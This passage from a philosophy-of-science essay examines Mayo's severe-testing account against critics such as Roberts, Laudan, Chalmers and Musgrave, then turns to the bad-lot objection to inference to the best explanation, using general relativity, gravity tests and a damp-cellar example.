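|---|---|
| The stars' apparent positions differ by the predicted amount between the eclipse plates and the comparison plates. | The plates are reliable, and the measurement errors are random. |
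| Light passing the sun's edge bent by 1.75 arcseconds during the eclipse. | Nothing else, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens, bent the light that reached one set of plates but not the other. |
| Light passing the sun's edge always bends by that amount. | Nothing unusual was happening in the sun at the time. |
| The sun's gravity always causes that amount of bending. | No other cause near the sun, such as the gas around it, contributes much. |

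If these assumptions only need to be true, scientists could have good evidence without being able to know it. If the assumptions must also pass severe tests, Roberts says, astronomers would have to rule out every possible lens between the Earth and the stars. He concludes that perhaps only the claim about the plates would survive. That claim follows from general relativity only with the untested assumptions, so scientists cannot use it to learn which errors the theory is free from.

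Mayo's standard is less demanding than this suggests, because it requires only that the assumptions do not bias the result. Researchers can often ensure this by varying the test so that trials do not share the same possible error. For example, a dust cloud in the way in 1919 is very unlikely to have bent radio waves from various quasars by the right amount half a century later. Roberts's objection is therefore stronger against the eclipse plates alone than against the combined evidence for the deflection.

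### Testing theories of gravity without assuming one

Even a perfect measurement of the deflection cannot distinguish between theories that predict the same deflection. In the 1960s and 1970s, physicists devised many rivals to general relativity that could all fit the classic observations. To compare them, they built the parametrized post-Newtonian framework, which Mayo describes using the physicist Clifford Will's work.

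The framework applies where gravity is weak and matter moves slowly, as in the solar system. Under those conditions, a large family of theories leads to equations of motion that differ only in the values of ten parameters. One parameter measures how much space curves around a mass, and another measures how far the gravitational effects of several masses depart from a simple sum. General relativity sets both to 1 and the other eight to 0. The zeros mean, for example, that gravity doesn't depend on a preferred location and that total momentum is conserved.

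Physicists then estimate the parameters from astronomical data. They don't have to assume that general relativity is true, because the equations allow other values. In each test, they take Einstein's value as the starting hypothesis and look for departures from it. If they find none, they cannot conclude that the value is exactly right, but they can rule out any departure large enough that the test would almost certainly have detected it. They can also rule out any theory that requires such a departure, even one that nobody has proposed yet.

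Roberts describes the framework as a ten-dimensional space in which each theory occupies a point. Better measurements confine the true theory to an ever smaller region. Will said that physicists designed the framework partly to avoid a bias towards accepting general relativity too early, which makes it a good example of the kind of testing Mayo recommends.

However, physicists interpret the measurements correctly only if the true theory is somewhere in that space. The framework covers only *metric* theories, which treat gravity as a feature of the geometry of space and time. All such theories imply the Einstein equivalence principle, which includes the claim that an uncharged test body's path under gravity depends on its starting point and velocity, but not on what it is made of.

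Physicists have tested that part with Eötvös experiments, which compare how different materials respond to gravity. For some materials, they have found that any violation must be smaller than about one part in a trillion. Roberts points out that the principle could still fail for materials that nobody has tested, or in places far from the solar system. If it did, the experiments would probably have given the same results. The framework therefore lets physicists avoid assuming any one theory of gravity, but they must still assume that the true theory belongs to a particular family.

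### Can a whole theory pass?

According to Roberts, Laudan called Mayo's piecemeal approach "balkanization" and considered it an evasive change of subject. Laudan had asked how evidence supports a large theory such as general relativity. Mayo explained how evidence supports many smaller claims drawn from that theory, which is useful to know but doesn't answer Laudan's question.

Mayo's own rules seem to prevent her from adding the smaller claims together. She notes that if a test probes H well but doesn't probe J at all, the combined claim "H and J" has very low severity. Her example joins general relativity to a claim about a weight-loss drug for rats, a combination that no measurement of starlight could make well tested. But the untested parts of general relativity are in the same position as the claim about the rats, at least until someone finds a way to test them. Mayo still maintains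 that a whole theory can pass once enough is known.

Roberts argues that this can never happen. The gravitational exponent that varies from place to place, mentioned earlier, is one instance of a general recipe:

1. Take any theory T that applies to all bodies throughout space and time. Every test of T so far has taken place within some limited region R.
2. Construct a rival, T′, with an extra field. Where the field is weak, T′ makes nearly the same predictions as T. Where it is strong, the predictions differ sharply.
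3. Add to T′ the hypothesis that the field is weak throughout R.

If T′ is true, T is false but will very probably pass every test carried out in R. T therefore does not satisfy Mayo's second clause, however many tests it has passed. T′ does not satisfy it either, because its own tests would probably have come out the same way if T were true.

This has happened with real theories. Newton's theory passed many tests whose results also agree with general relativity, within the precision available at the time. Roberts says that by Mayo's definition, none of those tests was even slightly severe for Newton's theory as a whole, even though nobody had thought of Einstein's theory when most of them took place.

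Mayo replies to critics who say that some unknown rival might always be responsible for a theory's success. She calls such a rival a rigged alternative, one that "by definition" agrees with any evidence taken to support H. She compares the critic to someone who weighs herself on several good scales, finds no change, and insists that they all go wrong only when the true weight is unknown, which would require the scales to read her mind. This way of arguing would reject every hypothesis, including the true ones, so it is highly unreliable.

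Roberts's T′ is not quite a rigged alternative in this sense, because it fits the evidence gathered so far but makes different predictions outside R, where a test could refute it. Mayo's reply is stronger against the recipe for constructing such rivals. Whenever T passes a test outside R, a critic can enlarge R to include that test and construct another rival. Someone who refused to accept T while the recipe still supplied a rival would never accept a universal theory, even a true one.

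That is a good reason not to use the recipe as an all-purpose objection, but it doesn't make the tests of T severe. Mayo's second clause requires that H have a low probability of passing under each way it could be false, including rivals that are easy to invent. Mayo comes close to conceding the point when she says that a tester can condemn the critic's strategy even when unable to show that H has passed severely. Restricting not-H to the question being asked doesn't help either, because if the question is whether T holds everywhere, "No, it fails outside R" is an answer.

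Mayo also argues that a local result may be enough to establish a large theory. Her example in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?* is general relativity's apparently unique prediction about gravitational waves. She argues that if physicists severely confirmed that pattern, they would rule out every other theory in the relevant domain without checking them one by one. This would be a powerful way to eliminate theories that predict a different pattern, but one can construct T′ to predict the same waves within R, so it would survive. It would also survive any number of further results if they all came from R.

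Mayo's best response is that Roberts's argument threatens much more than grand theories. She gives the example of researchers who find that high exposure to radioactive materials damages blood vessels, and infer that it would do so in other people with similar exposure. One could always say that the effect holds only for the people already studied. If that defeated the inference, she asks, why would anyone bother with randomised trials and careful controls? They would only help researchers describe data they already had.

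She is right that science needs such inferences, but they rest on the assumption that the people studied are not special in some relevant way. Researchers can check for many such differences, such as whether the subjects were unusually old, but not for every possible one. Mayo herself assumes, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that no higher power is interfering with her tests. So Roberts seems right that a theory about all of space and time cannot pass a severe test as Mayo defines it. Claims about a limited domain can pass, given modest assumptions about that domain, and scientists mostly use claims of this kind.

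### Roberts's repair

Roberts is not trying to refute Mayo. He would make severity relative to background assumptions, which need not have passed severe tests themselves. Measurements of the ten parameters, for example, would provide severe tests relative to the equivalence principle. Scientists must state these assumptions, and other researchers can then challenge them.

This risks making severity too easy to achieve, because almost any claim could pass with convenient enough assumptions. For example, if the cellar owner assumes that either condensation or ghosts must be causing the damp patch, and that ghosts never leave a wall damp, the patch is excellent evidence for condensation.

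Roberts therefore thinks a severe test should impress scientists only if its background assumptions make it possible to measure quantities that nobody could otherwise measure, and to do so in several independent ways whose results could disagree. The equivalence principle meets both conditions. The ten parameters might not be meaningful without it, and it lets physicists estimate the deflection parameter by several methods. Conflicting estimates would have meant that something was wrong with the assumptions, but so far the estimates have agreed. The assumption about ghosts doesn't qualify because it makes nothing measurable.

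Roberts calls such agreement a "risky" test of the assumptions rather than a severe one, because in general we can't estimate how often false assumptions would pass it. We would also expect the measurements to agree under a theory in which the equivalence principle holds only near the solar system. So the repair doesn't eliminate T′, but it shows which assumption excludes T′ and gives some reason to take that assumption seriously. This seems better than ignoring T′ or treating the existing tests as worthless, though it still doesn't provide the unconditional verdict on a whole theory that Laudan wanted.

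### The argument from coincidence

The philosopher Alan Chalmers also thought whole theories could not pass severe tests, but he concluded that scientists must be entitled to accept them on weaker grounds. In *The Life of Theory in the New Experimentalism* (2010), he placed Mayo among the "new experimentalists", who measure scientific progress by how experimental discoveries accumulate rather than by how one large theory replaces another. He thought her approach gave theories too small a role.

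Chalmers argued that a theory deserves acceptance when it correctly predicts a wide variety of otherwise unconnected phenomena and scientists have not adjusted its details to fit them. He reasoned that it would be an amazing coincidence if a false theory did so well. Newton's theory, for example, accounts for the tides as well as the orbits of planets and comets.

Mayo replies that the theory has passed a severe test after all if its successes would be an amazing coincidence were it false. Otherwise, there is no argument from coincidence. Either way, Chalmers has not identified a weaker kind of support that justifies accepting the whole theory.

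The history of Newton's theory supports Mayo. The theory was false, but its successes were not a coincidence, because general relativity makes almost the same predictions wherever gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. The successes supported only the claim that Newton's theory is approximately right under those conditions. Chalmers held that successful theories survive as limiting cases of the theories that replace them. Mayo points out that scientists then keep only a restricted version of the old theory, since accepting all of it alongside its replacement would mean accepting two theories that contradict each other.

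Mayo argues that varied tests strengthen a conclusion only when an error in one would not also affect the others. Weighing someone on several scales helps to rule out a faulty scale, but it does not show why his weight has stayed the same. Similarly, testing gravity on many materials would help to rule out a theory on which some materials fall differently, but if all the tests took place in the solar system, they would not help to rule out Roberts's T′.

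Chalmers's other argument was that scientists have to accept a theory beyond the areas where it is well tested, or they could not explore new areas. Mayo answers that they only need to assume it for the sake of argument. She cites the study of a binary pulsar, a dense, rapidly spinning star in orbit with a companion. Physicists worked out what each of several theories of gravity implied about the orbit. Rosen's bimetric theory, a rival to Einstein's, implied that the orbit should slow down, but it was speeding up. The Brans–Dicke theory, another rival, had an adjustable parameter and survived. The physicists could hardly have accepted all these theories, since they contradict one another.

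Mayo reports that by 2009 Chalmers had come to agree with her that one can sometimes separate the tested parts of a theory from the untested ones. He also seemed ready to say that an argument from coincidence confirms a theory only if no specified part of it could account for the same successes. This condition is hard for a theory as large as general relativity to meet, because the part that describes weak gravity is enough to explain every success in the solar system.

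## Best tested and well tested

Mayo ended her 1997 reply to Laudan by saying that his condition, comparative survival, is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for severity in her sense. She didn't argue for this there, but referred readers to her 1996 book. The cases that support it are spread across her work, and some are more convincing than others.

### Winning without a good test

Regulators use stress tests to find out whether a bank would survive an economic shock. Mayo points out that a pass means little if banks on the brink of collapse also get high marks. Suppose 80% of such banks would pass, and that Bank B passes while its only competitor fails. B has then passed a test that its rival failed, which is all Laudan's condition requires. But the claim "B is sound" has passed with a severity of only 0.20, because an unsound bank would have failed 20% of the time. The competitor's failure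 does not change how easily B could have passed.

Laudan could deal with this case by requiring the tests to be severe. Mayo notes that he doesn't clearly do so, and she inserts "(severe?)" before "tests" when she restates his definition. She thinks requiring severity wouldn't fix the definition, because each test might be severe for one consequence of a theory and leave the rest unexamined.

A hypothesis can also count as best tested just because it was proposed first. Mayo asks why anyone should believe the first explanation proposed for something merely because it has no competitors yet. If comparative survival means beating every known rival, a hypothesis without rivals qualifies automatically, even before anyone has tested it. Laudan surely didn't intend that, and he could insist on at least one defeated rival, but a silly rival would meet that requirement. The cellar owner could suggest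 that her damp patch is only a shadow, shine a torch on it, and see that it doesn't vanish. Condensation would then have survived a test that its only rival failed.

In another of Mayo's cases, someone makes up a hypothesis to fit the results. Suppose a man tosses a fair coin ten times, records the results, and then proposes that the coin was bound to land in exactly that sequence. His hypothesis implies all ten results, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair implies none of them. If a theory fails a test by implying nothing about the result, as Laudan's other writings suggest, the made-up hypothesis has passed ten tests that its rival failed. But it passed them with zero severity, because the man could have made up an equally good fit whatever the coin did. Laudan would object that the hypothesis is ad hoc and has no independent evidence. He would be right, but his objection is to how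 the man obtained the fit and doesn't depend on whether the rival failed.

### A good test without a defeated rival

It is harder to show that comparative survival is unnecessary. Mayo lists questions that scientists can investigate without any large theory, such as whether the dense bodies in an electron microscope image are real or produced by the instrument, and whether protease inhibitors slow HIV replication. Researchers could establish that a drug slows the virus without comparing theories of how it does so.

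Laudan might reply that "the drug does nothing" is a rival that failed the test. Every claim has a rival in this weak sense, its own denial, but he was comparing theories that scientists had worked out and proposed, and a denial isn't one of those. The two standards agree in a special case. If the known rivals cover every way a claim could be false, and each would very probably have failed the test, then a claim that survives the test they failed has passed a severe test.

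A claim can also pass a severe test without giving any theory an advantage. For example, the evidence for Einstein's value of the deflection is just as good if two theories of gravity both predict that value, although it then favors neither theory over the other. Mayo says that the two theories are not even rivals about the deflection, however much they disagree about what explains it.

The same thing happens with people and products, since more than one can be good. Suppose two pupils each answer all twenty questions correctly in the true-or-false exam described earlier. Someone guessing would do that about once in a million attempts, so there is excellent evidence that each pupil knows the material. Neither meets Laudan's condition, because neither passed anything the other failed, but that is a poor reason to distrust them.

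### Musgrave's case for believing the survivor

A theory that is best tested but not well tested might still be the reasonable one to believe. Musgrave defends this view as part of critical rationalism, which he learned from Popper and which holds that the best way to understand the world is to propose ideas and try to criticise them. His argument, as it appears in Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, and in Mayo's reconstruction, has three premises:

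1. A good reason for believing a theory need not show that the theory is true, or even probably true.
2. If a theory has withstood serious criticism better than its competitors, that is a good reason for believing it.
3. Theory T has withstood serious criticism better than its competitors.

It follows that it is reasonable to believe T, at least until someone finds a fault in it.

The first premise depends on a distinction between the act of believing and what is believed. Musgrave says that children who believe in Santa Claus because their parents told them about him are believing reasonably, though what they believe is false. The same is true of the many generations whose elders taught them that the earth stands still. He blames scepticism on the opposite view, which he calls "justificationism", that a reason for believing something must also show it to be true or likely. Sceptics have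 excellent arguments that we cannot prove our beliefs, but these are criticisms of the proofs, not of the beliefs themselves.

Most of Popper's followers think Musgrave has got Popper wrong, because they want to do without justification altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists him with Volker Gadenne and John Watkins as philosophers who brought back a form of justification. Musgrave quotes Gadenne's argument for bringing it back, which is that if nothing is ever justified, believing a claim is no better than believing its denial, and critical rationalism is just scepticism under another name. Schramm's *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* makes a different criticism, arguing that critical rationalism either leaves the problem of induction (how observed cases can support conclusions about unobserved ones) unsolved or becomes a kind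 of induction itself.

Mayo points out that Musgrave went further than Popper, who claimed only that we can sometimes justify *preferring* one theory to another. Musgrave replaced "preferring" with "believing", and he needs his second premise for that step.

### Mayo's objection

Mayo is willing to grant the first premise. In her example, medical trials show that patients tolerate a treatment better if they believe they can make their disease vanish by willpower. A patient might then have a good reason to believe this, even if no patient has ever managed it, because the belief has a practical benefit. But if the benefit of believing the best-tested theory is supposed to be that we end up with true beliefs, we need some assurance that we usually will.

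She therefore proposes a condition. If a method would very probably pick out a theory as best tested even when the theory is false, being picked out does not make the theory reasonable to believe. She thinks critical rationalism fails this condition, because a theory can rank as best tested when nobody has looked for its faults, or when its competitors have done slightly worse.

Neyman and Pearson's statistical tests fit Musgrave's first premise perfectly, but statisticians have to show that the tests rarely misclassify. Mayo finds nothing comparable in the writings of the critical rationalists.

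She also accuses them of a "bait and switch". People agree that surviving serious criticism counts in a theory's favour because they take "serious" to mean criticism that would probably have exposed the theory's faults. But the rule they are then given favours whichever theory has done best so far, even if nobody has criticised that theory effectively.

Musgrave had made her task easier by admitting that he could defend his rule only by its own standard, by arguing that it withstands criticism better than other rules. He saw that the rule "believe anything said in a paper by Alan Musgrave" would also meet its own standard if it appeared in one of his papers. He thought this was no special objection to his rule, because every general principle of rational belief is in the same position.

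Mayo disagrees. She imagines two catalogues of books in print, one complete and one careless, each with an instruction on its first page to trust the catalogue. The instructions are equally self-supporting, but we would trust the complete catalogue because its compilers check with every publisher. We can examine a rule for choosing theories in the same way, by asking how often people who followed it would accept something they shouldn't.

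### Musgrave's reply

Musgrave was puzzled that Mayo saw a conflict. Critical rationalists need some account of what makes a test serious, and he sees no reason they cannot adopt hers. Their rule would then be that it is reasonable to believe the theory that best survives serious criticism *in Mayo's sense*. He adds that the rule never justified believing an untested first hypothesis, since an untested hypothesis cannot be better tested than another.

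He also denies that Mayo has shown his rule to be unreliable. She would have to show that people who follow it adopt false claims more often than true ones, but she only describes ways it could go wrong. He says he caused part of the confusion himself by once writing that critical rationalists deny that their method is reliable. He should have written that they need not *prove* it reliable before adopting it.

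Musgrave argues that a method can be reasonable without being reliable, as long as nobody has found out that it is unreliable. He compares this to a belief, which can be reasonable without being true as long as the believer hasn't found out that it is false. Anyone who demands proof that a method is reliable must use some method to prove it, and must then either prove that method reliable too or argue in a circle. Musgrave rejects the careless catalogue and the rule about his own papers because neither withstands obvious criticism.

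Musgrave then objects that Mayo's account can't be used to decide which theories to believe. A teacher adds up her students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, divides by the number of students, and gets 1121. By Mayo's standard, this severely tests the claim that the class average is 1121, since the sum would have come out differently if that claim were false. But if "false" means only "wrong about this class", the crazy hypothesis that *every* class averages 1121 has passed a severe test too. Mayo avoids this by crediting only the claim about the one class. Musgrave replies that she is then testing only a theory's consequences, and not the theory itself.

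Musgrave returned to the dispute in *Revisiting Critical Rationalism* (2009), a chapter in the collection *Error and Inference*, arguing that critical rationalism and severe testing are compatible and that Mayo, Chalmers and Laudan should all become critical rationalists. According to Staley's *(Almost) All about error* (2012), Musgrave also repeats the charge that Mayo has "nothing to say" about whether to adopt general theories. La Caze's review of the collection, also titled *Error and Inference*, reports Mayo's answer that her approach has the advantage of identifying which parts of a theory we should accept, namely those that have passed severe tests.

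### Where the disagreement lies

A rule that selects among proposed theories can only select a true one if somebody has proposed it. If the true theory were among those proposed in 40% of inquiries, someone who always believed the best-tested theory would be right at most 40% of the time, however good the tests were. Mayo doesn't show that the real figure is low, and Musgrave doesn't show that it is high.

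Musgrave's comparison between methods and beliefs is appealing, but in making it he concedes more to Mayo than he suggests. Suppose a company sells a home test for an infection, and nobody has tried the test on an infected person or shown that it is unreliable. Musgrave could say that using the test still isn't reasonable, because it hasn't yet withstood any criticism. But serious criticism of the test would consist largely of finding out how often it misses infections, which is what Mayo wanted to know.

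His offer to adopt Mayo's notion of severity works well for narrow claims, but passing the severe test is then the reason to believe them, whether or not any rival failed. The comparison with rivals matters only for theories too broad to pass a severe test as a whole. Under the amended rule, we should believe the untested parts of such a theory because its tested parts did better than those of its rivals.

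The crazy hypothesis about SAT scores shows the problem. Suppose its only rival is that every class averages 1000. The teacher's calculation refutes the rival and agrees with the crazy hypothesis, which is now the best tested hypothesis, but nobody should believe it. Musgrave would say that it faces other serious criticism, since we know that classes differ. That is true, but for many scientific theories we have no such knowledge about the untested parts, so we would have nothing to correct us if we followed the rule.

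Musgrave is right that Mayo offers no rule for believing whole theories, and Mayo says she never intended to offer one. This would be a serious gap if the only alternative were to believe nothing, as Musgrave's remarks about scepticism imply. But someone can believe the well-tested parts of a theory, suspend judgment about the rest, and still prefer the theory to its competitors. Musgrave's argument gives a good reason to choose the best-tested theory if one has to choose, but it doesn't show that one has to believe that theory.

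### What a comparison does establish

The claim that T does better than R on this task can itself pass a severe test. Suppose two surveyors, T and R, each diagnose the cause of damp in the same cellars, and a builder opens the walls to find the real cause. Only the cellars where exactly one surveyor is right help to compare them. If the surveyors were equally good, each of these cellars would be as likely to favour R as T.

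| Cellars where only T is right | Cellars where only R is right | Does T meet Laudan's condition? | Severity of "T is better than R" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 15 | 5 | No | 0.98 |

The severity in each row is the chance that T would have won fewer of the informative cellars if T and R were equally good. With a single informative cellar, T meets Laudan's condition, but equally good surveyors would produce that result half the time. With twenty, T fails the condition because R was right five times when T was wrong, yet the evidence that T is better is strong. So comparative survival is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test, even of the claim that T is better than R.

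Suppose the last row comes from an inspection of 200 cellars, in which both surveyors were right about 45 and both were wrong about 135. T was therefore right 60 times and R 50 times. This is good evidence that T is better than R, but also overwhelming evidence that T is usually wrong.

A conclusion about T alone requires testing T against a standard that doesn't depend on R, such as being right nine times out of ten. This is easy when the results include T's own score, as they do here. If they include only the ranking, as when a chess player wins a match, one also needs to know how good R is. If there is good evidence that R is right at least 85% of the time and that T is at least as accurate as R, one can conclude that T is also right at least 85% of the time. However, the risks of error add up. If each piece of evidence comes from a procedure that misleads at most 3% of the time, the combined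 conclusion could be wrong up to 6% of the time. R's 85% must also have been measured on the same kind of cellar, since a surveyor who is good with new houses may be poor with old ones.

The test must also include the cases in which T is likely to go wrong. For theories, Mayo suggests constructing an alternative that agrees with T on everything tested so far and differs elsewhere. The alternative shows which parts of T the tests have missed, though its agreement with T so far doesn't make it as well tested. She says this strategy was central to developing rivals to general relativity. For the surveyors, one could list the causes of damp that none of the 200 cellars had.

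Comparisons do have an advantage over absolute scores because errors that affect both sides equally cancel out. If the builder marks ten of each surveyor's wrong diagnoses as right, their scores rise to 70 and 60, but the difference is still ten. For the same reason, a comparison cannot reveal a fault that both sides share. If both surveyors learned from a handbook that never mentions drains, they will both misdiagnose every cellar with a broken drain, and each of those cellars will count as a tie.

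## Rivals nobody has thought of

Scientists can compare only the theories that somebody has proposed, and the true one may not be among them.

### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen used this problem to attack inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. He pointed out that we choose from the hypotheses people happen to have come up with, so our choice "may well be the best of a bad lot". Believing a hypothesis means at least thinking it more likely true than false. We can't think that of the best one unless we also think the truth is probably among the hypotheses we compared, and comparing them doesn't show that it is.

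Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, adapts an example from van Fraassen. A man hears scratching and the patter of little feet in his wall, and his cheese disappears. He thinks of three explanations: somebody is playing an elaborate prank, he is hallucinating and losing his memory, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but he has forgotten about mice, so he would be foolish to believe it.

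Dellsén uses the case against the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who had defended inference to the best explanation by comparing it with deduction. Even a valid deduction can have a false conclusion if its premises are false, so Schupbach thought it unfair to blame the inference for a bad list of candidate explanations. But the man's premises are true, since he did hear scratching and the prank is the best explanation he has thought of. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and a good inductive inference from true premises should at least make its conclusion probable.

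Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, rejects van Fraassen's argument but states it clearly, as two premises:

1. *Ranking:* Scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of by how likely each is to be true. However, testing doesn't show them how likely the top theory is.
2. *No privilege:* Scientists have no reason to suppose that their way of coming up with theories makes it likely that a true one is on the list.

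If both premises hold, scientists never have good reason to believe their best theory. Lipton compares them to someone who believes that Jones will win the Olympics when all he knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

Unlike the general problem of induction, the argument allows that scientists can rank theories almost perfectly. A complete list of possible theories would remove the difficulty it raises, but would not remove the contrastive underdetermination described earlier, in which the evidence supports several theories equally well.

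Stathis Psillos challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to be off the list of theories considered than on it. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) replied that van Fraassen doesn't have to, since anyone who says that we must believe the best explanation has to give a reason to think that the truth is on the list. This seems right, because someone with no idea whether the list contains the truth should suspend judgment about whether the best explanation on it is true.

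Van Fraassen also offered an argument that our best theory is probably false. Many theories, most of them never formulated, must explain the evidence at least as well as ours does. They contradict each other, so most of them are false. If we know nothing else that bears on whether ours is true, we should treat it as a random member of the group. Van Fraassen admitted he thought something was wrong with this argument, but he maintained that believers in inference to the best explanation could not answer it on their own terms. The weak step is probably the assumption that all these theories deserve the same probability. If ours deserves a much higher probability than the others, it could still have a good chance of being true even though most of the group is false.

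Having to choose a theory doesn't solve the problem either. Van Fraassen borrows an example from William James, in which a walker in the mountains must either jump across a crevasse or spend a night in the open that will almost certainly kill her. She jumps, but that doesn't show she expects to reach the other side.

### What odds of eighteen to one leave open

Suppose the cellar owner has thought only of condensation (T) and a leaking pipe (R), and let U stand for every cause she hasn't thought of. She closes the stopcock, and the patch stays wet. The probability of that was 0.9 under T, 0.05 under R and 0.9 under U (these numbers are invented, as before).

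This result favours T over R by 0.9 to 0.05, or 18 to 1. But the probability of T also depends on how likely each possibility was beforehand:

P(T | x) = P(T)·P(x | T) / [P(T)·P(x | T) + P(R)·P(x | R) + P(U)·P(x | U)]

| | T | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| If U starts at 0.4: before the test | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| after the test | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| If U starts at 0.05: before the test | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 |
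| after the test | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The evidence against the pipe is the same in both cases, but condensation is probably false in one and probably true in the other.

Stronger evidence against a leaking pipe would hardly raise the probability of condensation. Even if a leak could not have left the patch wet, that probability would have risen only to 0.43 in the first case. The result is equally likely under condensation and under the unstated causes, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 4 however strong the evidence against a leak is.

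The test also makes it less likely that the truth is on her list. In the first case, the probability that one of her two candidates is true falls from 0.60 to 0.44, because she has nearly eliminated one of them. So the surviving candidate can still be more likely false than true, even if the list probably contained the truth when she started. With these figures, and with T and R equally likely at first, condensation ends up more likely true than false only if U starts below about 0.32.

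Believing the best explanation only if it is also a good one solves only part of the problem. Dellsén writes in *Explanatory Consolidation* that many philosophers have assumed this condition works, and Lipton suggests that a more accurate name for the inference might be "Inference to the Best Explanation if the Best is Sufficiently Good". The condition would stop the man with the missing cheese from believing in the prank. But it would not stop someone from believing that condensation caused a patch that stays wet, because condensation is a good explanation, even though a neighbour's broken drain would explain the patch just as well.

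### How often the truth has been missing

The calculation needs a probability for U, which we might look for in the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Votsis explains in a review of the book that the evidence of the time supported these missing alternatives roughly as well as it supported the theories scientists held. Later scientists thought of the alternatives and accepted them. Stanford expects the same to happen to our own theories. Another review notes that he draws his evidence from biology, although philosophers have usually focused on physics in this debate.

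General relativity is another example, since nobody had thought of it when Newton's theory passed most of its tests. Because scientists later adopted such alternatives, they are harder to dismiss than the ones Roberts constructs by recipe.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes Stanford's argument as a version of underdetermination combined with a historical argument like the "pessimistic induction", which holds that scientists will probably have to abandon today's theories because they have had to abandon so many others. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, answers Chakravartty's suggestion that the new argument is a distraction. He thinks it improves on the pessimistic induction because it helps explain why science falls short. Stanford's reason is that scientists hadn't thought of the right alternative,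 whereas a list of abandoned theories shows only that they were wrong.

If the truth had been missing from the list in four out of ten similar inquiries, 0.4 would be a sensible starting probability for U. But it is hard to decide which inquiries are similar. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* presents Stanford's claim as one about the most fundamental areas of science, and the history of those areas is a poor guide to damp walls. One could ask a builder who has opened hundreds of damp walls how often the cause was something nobody had suggested, but nobody has a comparable record for theories of gravity.

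The historical record is also likely to be biased. An inquiry counts as having missed the truth only after someone has found what it missed, so unnoticed failures look like successes. But a historian looking for overlooked theories will naturally study the great upheavals and not the many routine inquiries that found the right answer quickly. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Stanford's cases are a good reason not to set U near zero for a fundamental theory, but they don't give a precise value.

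### Lipton's two replies

Lipton thought he could defeat the bad-lot argument without estimating how often scientists miss the truth. He noted that they need only a list that must contain the truth, not a list of every possible theory. A theory and its denial make such a list. For example, either a virus causes a certain disease or it doesn't. If scientists can reliably rank these two claims, they can find out which is true.

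Dellsén replies that the denial of a theory is often too vague to compare with the theory itself. Suppose someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary would explain all this, but "there was no burglary" explains none of it, so the burglary hypothesis wins automatically. The same reasoning would favour "a bear did it" over "no bear did it".

Lipton anticipated some resistance and suggested an indirect way to compare a theory T with its denial. If a more detailed theory implies T and ranks above the denial of T, then T must also rank above its denial. Dellsén points out that this doesn't make the comparison easier. Someone who can't compare "there was a burglary" with "there was no burglary" won't do better at comparing "there was a burglary at noon" with "there was no burglary".

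Lipton's reply works when the denial of a hypothesis yields a definite prediction, as it does for Mayo's narrow questions, such as whether the sun deflects starlight by more than a given amount. The claim that general relativity is false yields no definite prediction.

His other reply is more ambitious. He tries to show that the two premises contradict each other. Scientists rank new theories using background theories about how their instruments work, how to describe the data, and which hypotheses are plausible to begin with. If most of the background theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be too. So scientists who rank reliably must have background theories that are mostly true, or nearly so. They chose those theories from earlier lists, so the truth, or something close to it, must usually have been on those lists.

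To show that skill at ranking theories isn't enough, Lipton imagines two isolated scientific communities that have always been equally good at it. One was lucky enough to think of true theories in the past, while the other thought only of wildly false ones. He argues that they would not be equally good at judging a new theory today.

Wray (2008), in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti-realism*, answers that the contradiction disappears once we understand "reliable" as van Fraassen's side means it. Dellsén develops a similar answer by separating two abilities:

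- *Following the evidence:* ranking one theory above another when the total evidence supports it more.
- *Tracking the truth:* ranking one theory above another when it is closer to the truth.

Early twentieth-century geologists judged their evidence correctly and still ranked the wrong theory first. They put the theory of fixed continents above Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, partly because the evidence suggested that continents could not move as fast as Wegener's theory required. The balance of evidence changed only in the 1950s or 1960s, with the help of new technology for studying the ocean floor.

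Van Fraassen needs to grant only that scientists can follow the evidence, which they can do even if their background theories are false. Tracking the truth requires largely true background theories, but he has no reason to grant that scientists can do it. Dellsén concludes that Lipton's argument depends on switching between the two meanings.

This answers the charge of contradiction but weakens the critic's position. As Lipton states the ranking premise, the truth would probably come first if it were on the list, which is close to saying that scientists can track it. A critic who withdraws this concession can no longer claim that scientists could not justify belief *even if* they were excellent judges of the theories they had considered.

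Lipton's reply would also have limited use if it succeeded, because it would reassure us about science in general without showing whether a particular list of explanations is missing something. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to come up with anything close to the truth, and denies only that reliable rankers could *always* fail. The cellar owner's background beliefs about stopcocks and brick may all be true, and she may be right to rank condensation above the pipe, but she still hasn't thought of the drain.

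### When a failed search counts as evidence

Suppose the owner looks hard for other explanations and finds none. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue that such a failure can support the theory she already has. They were interested in fields such as string theory, which makes its distinctive predictions about energies far higher than present experiments can reach. Some physicists trust string theory partly because nobody has found a satisfactory alternative.

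Their conclusion is that the theory is more likely to be *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations, which is a weaker claim than truth. They treat two theories that make exactly the same predictions as one, and they don't count a small change to a parameter as a new theory. The argument then has four steps:

1. There is some unknown number of alternatives that satisfy the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments.
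2. The more alternatives there are, the more likely a search is to find one. A failed search therefore suggests that there are few.
3. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that scientists have already found an adequate theory.
4. A failed search therefore makes it more likely that the existing theory is adequate.

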